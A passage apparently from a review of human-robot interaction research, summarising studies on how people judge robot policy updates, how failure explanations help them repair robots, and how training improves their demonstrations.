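Once a robot has changed, somebody has to decide whether to keep the new version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this decision with 280 people and a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. Participants knew how many points each ball was worth. In each of five rounds they marked the agent's wrong moves, and software switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with their corrections. Each group learned about the update in a different way:

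- One group only read a notice that the agent had changed, and had to accept the update.
- Another saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback.
- A third saw both policies on a random board.
- The last saw both on the board where their scores differed most.

A choice counted as correct if the chosen policy scored better on average over 18 boards. People who saw the board with the greatest contrast chose correctly most often. The difference was largest for harmful updates, which this group judged correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the feedback board again.

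Participants had read that updates could make the agent worse, yet those who saw the feedback board accepted more than half of the harmful ones. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a default belief that feedback helps. That belief is not unreasonable as a guess, since updates improved average performance 65% of the time in the group that had to accept them all. The display may also have contributed. The software chose updates that agreed with the person's corrections, so the feedback board may often have shown a real improvement that did not extend to other boards.

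People were about equally satisfied with both displays, and they felt that the feedback board showed the effect of their feedback more clearly.

Choosing examples for contrast is harder outside a game. The software found the most revealing board by using the true scoring rule, which a robot learning from feedback doesn't have. The most striking example can also be unrepresentative. Suppose an update saves the delivery robot 10 seconds in each of nine corridors but slows it by 60 seconds in a tenth. The update saves three seconds per corridor on average, but the display would show only the tenth corridor. Staff should see both that corridor and the average.

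### Does explaining a failure help people fix it?

Often the person nearest a stuck robot only needs to get it moving again. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people who had never physically worked with a robot helped a real Baxter robot fill a shelf. The robot sometimes failed to pick up, carry or place an object, and then gave a short, medium or detailed message.

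When the robot could not reach the right shelf, 18% of people solved the problem in the first round after a short message ("I can't place the object", "Place it for me"), compared with 61% after a detailed one. When it could not pick something up, everyone succeeded with either message, because the problem was obvious. More detail did not always help. When an object was too heavy, 82% succeeded after the short message, 55% after a moderately detailed one and 97% after the detailed one.

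The medium and detailed messages both gave the reason, but the medium one only asked people to place the object, while the detailed one asked them to put it in the place the robot could not reach. In the fourth round, 8 of the 11 people who always heard the detailed message solved the reaching problem, compared with 4 of 11 with the medium message and 2 of 11 with the short one. The specific instruction may therefore have helped as much as the reason. Khanna and colleagues found large differences in repairs but no significant difference in satisfaction with the explanations.

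Explanations that give the reason for a robot's failure help people diagnose it. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 non-experts a simulated robot that got stuck in a kitchen. People improved most at naming the cause and the remedy when the explanation gave both the reason for the failure and the last step the robot had completed. They did not have to carry out the remedy.

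A good explanation for one person may be useless to another. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) had people follow written requests for help in a browser game. Given the same 321 requests, people with labels or other reference information succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for people without it. In a repair task, requests that used only the names of parts worked for 7.3% of people without labels, while requests that described what the parts looked like worked for 68.8%. These were different requests, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Requests written by language models still left a gap of 16 percentage points. For the nurse, "wipe the black disc on top of me" would probably be more useful than "lidar fault".

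Other studies measure what people like. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), 54 people rated robots that acknowledged their failures higher for trust and intelligence. In *RFM-HRI* by Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), people working with a robotic hospital crash cart strongly preferred it to recover from failures by speaking. Neither result shows that people repaired more failures.

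People also have to notice that something is wrong. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), some users missed the robot's failure and never pressed the button that would have corrected it. In the experiments by Khanna, Das and their colleagues, the researchers knew the cause of each failure in advance, but when a learned policy fails, somebody may first have to find the cause, for instance with a reverse world model.

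### Longer courses and larger policies

Most of these experiments lasted one session. An exception is *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), which trained people to give better demonstrations. In simulation, variation in path, contact or timing between demonstrations cut the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average, even though every demonstration completed the task. The researchers therefore judged demonstrations by how well a robot performed after learning from them, and turned the results into visual guidance in augmented reality.

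In a study of 20 novices, robots taught by trained people had success rates 63 points higher on block tasks and 55 points higher on a longer task than robots taught by untrained people, even after the guidance was gone. Two months later, without a refresher, the trained group still led by 24 points on avoiding obstacles and 39 on handling unfamiliar fruit. These gains are far larger than the gain from naming an uncertain feature, though the tasks and measures differ. The guidance taught people what makes a good lesson but did not explain why a particular robot had acted as it did.

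The reward-learning studies also used a few features that people could name. A vision-language-action model has no such list, so it would need a further method to detect and report uncertainty about a feature like "distance to the laptop". The RECAP method described earlier trains such models on experts' corrections, but its results don't show whether explanations would improve those corrections.

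*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these large models forget surprisingly little as they learn new tasks. But a model that retains its old tasks can still learn the wrong thing from a push, so engineers need to rerun familiar tasks after each update and also test situations that the correction was not meant to affect.
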